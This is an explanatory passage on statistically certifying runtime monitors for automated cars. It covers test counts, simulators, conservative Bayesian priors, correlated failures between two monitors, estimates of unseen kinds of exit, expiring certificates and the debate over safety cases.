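A test team that can stage an exit every ten minutes needs 500 hours, instead of 300,000, to collect 2,995 exits. A simulator is quicker and puts nobody in danger. But the team chooses these exits, so the miss rate it measures depends on its choices. It has to measure the miss rate for each kind of exit separately and weight the results by how often each kind occurs on the road.

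A simulator may also leave out whatever causes the misses. Suppose 2% of real exits involve condensation on the camera, which the simulator doesn't model, and the monitor misses a tenth of those. The real miss rate is then at least 0.2%, twice the budget, even if the monitor catches all 30,000 simulated exits.

The same statistical limit applies when comparing the simulator with reality. If the maker recreates 59 real exits and the simulated monitor behaves like the real one every time, the simulator can still be wrong about up to 5% of exits. Lowering that limit to 0.1% by comparing outcomes would take 2,995 real exits, and with that many the maker would hardly need the simulator. The team can make better use of scarce real data by checking the simulator's physics. It can measure how far away the camera detects a lorry at many levels of visibility, and check that the simulator gives the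 same distances. Each measurement then supports many simulated exits, but the team will still miss the effect of condensation unless someone thinks to test for it.

Developers can also put the real camera and computer into the simulation, which Hawkins and colleagues say can make the test data more representative. GlobalAutoRegs lists a June 2026 proposal that would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues for firmer rules on when to stop testing, how much risk remains, and what makers may claim about a simulator's fidelity.

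### Counting what the assessor already believes

An authority usually knows something about a monitor before the road test. Engineers may have verified its software, or similar monitors may have worked well for years. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results, but the assessor normally has to assign a probability to every possible miss rate first. Few assessors could justify those probabilities, and when misses are rare, the result depends heavily on exactly which ones they choose.

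Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) apply *conservative Bayesian inference* in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. This method requires only a partial belief from the assessor, such as "I am 90% sure that the miss rate is at most 0.01%". Many complete distributions fit that belief. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim, so the assessor can't gain confidence from an unjustified assumption.

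The extended version of that work, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proves what the worst distribution looks like. It puts all the probability on two values. Let θ be the prior confidence that the miss rate is at most ε, the level the engineers aimed for, and let e be the looser limit in the certificate. After n exits without a miss, the worst case is that a good monitor sits exactly at ε and a bad one only just above e. The confidence that the miss rate is within e is then at least

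θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − e)ⁿ]

With ε at 0.01% and e at 0.1%, the number of exits needed for 95% confidence is:

| Prior confidence θ | Exits without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand can accept less than a third of the classical test, while a sceptical one needs more than the classical 2,995. The last row shows a risk in this approach, because an assessor who starts 95% sure needs no road test, and the certificate then rests entirely on the prior.

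The method also needs a floor, the lowest miss rate that is technically possible. Suppose it is 0.001%, due to hardware faults that no software can prevent. With 90% prior confidence, one miss raises the number of exits the maker needs from 830 to 5,405. The increase is large because a very good monitor would hardly ever miss an exit, so even one miss is strong evidence against the monitor being very good.

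Skipping the floor and still assuming that a good monitor sits at 0.01% gives only 3,388 exits. That assumption was cautious when there were no misses, but it makes one miss easier to attribute to a good monitor. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns about naive attempts at conservatism, like this one, that end in over-optimism.

The argument depends on how θ is estimated. The same work suggests basing it on the fraction of similar systems, similarly proved free of safety faults, that turned out to be free of them after extensive use. There may be enough history to support a θ of 90% for a simple check of the car's position against a map, but there is very little for a neural network that recognises fog.

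### Adding a second monitor

A maker might hope to avoid the long test by using two monitors, either of which can trigger the warning. Showing that each monitor misses at most 3% of exits takes 99 exits. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.09%, which is within the budget.

The multiplication is valid only if the monitors miss exits independently. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby, who wrote about two-channel safety systems in 2012, explain why this usually can't be assumed: some cases are harder than others, and often for both channels. Let a(x) and b(x) be the probabilities that each monitor misses exit x. Averaged over all exits, the probability that both miss is

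average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive when the same exits are hard for both monitors. Suppose that 3% of exits combine fog with low sun, and that each monitor misses 90% of those but only 0.3% of the rest. Each monitor then misses about 3% of exits overall. Both miss 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the hard exits, or about 2.4% of all exits. That is about 27 times the 0.09% obtained by multiplying the two overall miss rates, so adding the second monitor only reduces the miss rate from about 3% to 2.4%.

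Dependence can be weaker than this. Together, the three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested missed 52% of the network's mistakes, and they would have missed 49% if they had been independent. But each monitor checked something different, and two neural networks trained on the same foggy pictures are less likely to complement each other. If two monitors have opposite weaknesses, as a camera and a roadside visibility sensor might in low sun, the covariance is negative and they miss fewer exits together than multiplying their miss rates suggests. The maker has to test the pair together on the same exits, and add up their false alarms too.

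Littlewood and Rushby also describe a case in which multiplication is sound. Suppose the second monitor is so simple that it may contain no faults. The probability that both monitors miss a random exit is then at most the first monitor's miss rate times the probability that the second has any fault. If each is 3%, the bound is again 0.09%, without assuming that the monitors fail independently. A map check could plausibly be free of faults, but a fog detector could not. The assessor still has to be careful about doubts that affect both numbers, for example because one team wrote the requirements for both monitors.

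### Kinds of exit that nobody has seen

ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether the developers know of them. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the aim as shrinking the unsafe part, including situations that are both unsafe and unknown. A method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while trying to break the Enigma cipher offers a way to estimate how much of that part is left. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), the method's estimate of the probability of unseen events is proportional to the number of events that have appeared exactly once.

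Suppose that engineers have recorded 3,000 exits and sorted them into kinds, such as heavy rain, glare or a missing lane marking. Twelve kinds have appeared exactly once. The probability that the next exit is of a new kind is then about

12 / 3,000 = 0.4%

If we remove one exit at random from the record, the probability that its kind is absent from the rest equals the share of recorded exits whose kind appears only once. The next exit has about the same probability of being a new kind.

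If the monitor misses every new kind of exit, those misses alone come to 0.4% of exits, four times the budget. If it catches half of them by their symptoms, the misses still come to twice the budget. At one exit per 100 driving hours, a new kind turns up about every 25,000 hours, or every 25 days in a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive an hour a day.

The estimate depends on three assumptions that an inspector should check. The exits must come from the roads and seasons in which customers will drive. The record must include exits that the monitor missed, which are the ones most likely to be of a new kind. The engineers must sort exits into kinds consistently, because dividing "rain" into ten kinds by intensity and time of day creates more kinds seen only once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to conditions seen too few times. A maker could use it to estimate what share of exits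 will be of kinds with fewer than 59 examples, too few to support even a claim of a 5% miss rate.

An estimate of zero shouldn't reassure anyone either, since it may be luck that no kind appears exactly once in a short record. A stricter test is to freeze the list of kinds and then collect 2,995 more exits. If every new exit is of a listed kind, the maker can conclude, with the same 95% confidence as before, that unlisted kinds make up no more than 0.1% of exits.

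Finding and fixing new kinds of exit one by one may help less than expected. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that if dangerous situations follow a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of them before release may be economically infeasible. For example, new exits might come from 1,000 causes, each occurring once in 25 million hours. Together they produce one new exit every 25,000 hours, and fixing ten of the causes reduces that rate by only 1%.

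### Certificates that expire

An authority doesn't have to choose between a full approval and none. It can release the car in steps and let each step supply evidence for the next. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and co-authors that does this with conservative Bayesian inference, under the name *confidence bootstrapping*. The classical figures from above give a simple version:

| Exits so far, none missed | Miss rate the test supports | Driving hours to the next step | Expected injuries, at most |
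|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 24,000 | 0.12 |
| 299 | 1% | 269,600 | 0.27 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | Full release | One in 10 million hours |

The expected number of injuries over the two steps together could be as high as 0.39, compared with 0.03 over the same hours for a car that already met the target. Trained safety drivers would reduce the risk, but they would also change the takeovers the test is supposed to measure.

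Each step should cover conditions similar to the last. If 90% of the first 2,995 exits happened because the motorway ended, only about 300 had other causes, which is enough to support a miss rate of 1%. The maker can't apply the 0.1% figure to a region where weather causes most exits.

A certificate for the motorway car could therefore carry conditions such as these:

- It applies to one software version and to the roads, seasons and speeds in which the maker collected the evidence.
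- It lapses after a stated number of driving hours unless the maker submits new results.
- An independent reviewer searches a random sample of uneventful drives for missed exits.
- The authority restricts or suspends use if the reviewer finds more misses than a stated limit.

The limit on monthly misses should account for chance and for misses that reviewers don't find. A fleet that meets 10,000 exits a month at a miss rate of 0.1% will average ten misses a month, but by chance it will have 16 or more in about one month in 20. An authority that suspended the certificate at 16 would therefore suspend a sound monitor about every 20 months. If reviewers find only half of the misses, however, a limit of 16 would let the miss rate rise well past the target before anyone noticed.

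Regulators also want indicators that warn of danger before injuries occur. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of such indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. These indicators could show that a fleet is encountering more dangerous situations, but not whether its warnings came late.

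Software updates cause the most difficulty for a renewable certificate. Strictly, each update resets the count of exits to zero. With monthly updates, a maker would need 10,000 cars each driving an hour a day to encounter 2,995 exits before the next update. The maker can recover some evidence by replaying recorded exits through the new monitor. This works well if only the monitor has changed, since the car would have driven the same way until the warning. If the driving software has changed too, the new car might have approached the fog at another speed. The maker also has to keep some recordings away from the engineers, who would otherwise tune the update to pass.

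With conservative Bayesian methods, an assessor can carry over part of the old evidence if there are grounds for believing that the update didn't make things worse. That belief is hardest to justify for a retrained neural network, which may predict one kind of exit better and another worse. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a Dutch presentation to a UN working group in October 2026 proposes auditing the manufacturer's AI management so that model updates don't need re-approval. Such an audit would save a lot of work, but it wouldn't measure the updated model's miss rate.

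### The dispute over safety cases

Supporters of safety cases argue that tests alone cannot show that a system's failures are very rare. To show by driving alone that fatal crashes happen at most once in 10 billion miles, a company would have to drive 30 billion miles without one. An authority that accepted only test results could never approve a system whose failures are that rare, and could not have approved WAAS, the satellite system that guides aeroplanes. Hawkins and colleagues note that tests also only sample the boundary of the ODD. A safety argument can cover all of it, and an inspector can see which assumptions to challenge. A recital in the European Union's rules for driverless vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, gives the systems' complexity as the reason for requiring manufacturers' documentation in addition to tests.

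Critics can object that an argument adds no observations. In the table of prior confidence, a persuasive document that raises an assessor's confidence from 80% to 95% has the same effect as 1,731 exits, without making the car any safer. The manufacturer writes the document, chooses the evidence and knows the weak points best. The authority may have no figure to check the document against, because the draft global regulation set no quantitative performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a British paper from September 2026 lists requirements in Regulation 185 that lack any specific provision for assessing them. The arguments also go out of date, as Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance say of any safety assurance that stays fixed while conditions change.

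The disagreement is partly empirical, because one could count how often past safety cases were wrong. Aviation has decades of such history, including the storms that exposed a gap in the WAAS threat list within four months. Almost no such history exists for learned monitors on public roads, so nobody can say whether a convincing case for one deserves 50% or 95% confidence.

Until that record exists, it seems reasonable to rely more on arguments where the exit is simple. For a motorway end, a verified map check and a modest number of tests may be enough. For fog, an argument might justify cutting the 2,995 exits to 1,731, but hardly to zero, and the authority should ask the maker to state the prior confidence the reduction assumes. For unlisted exits, neither an argument nor a test before release is likely to support 0.1%, so the authority would have to limit how many cars are exposed while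 the count of new kinds falls.
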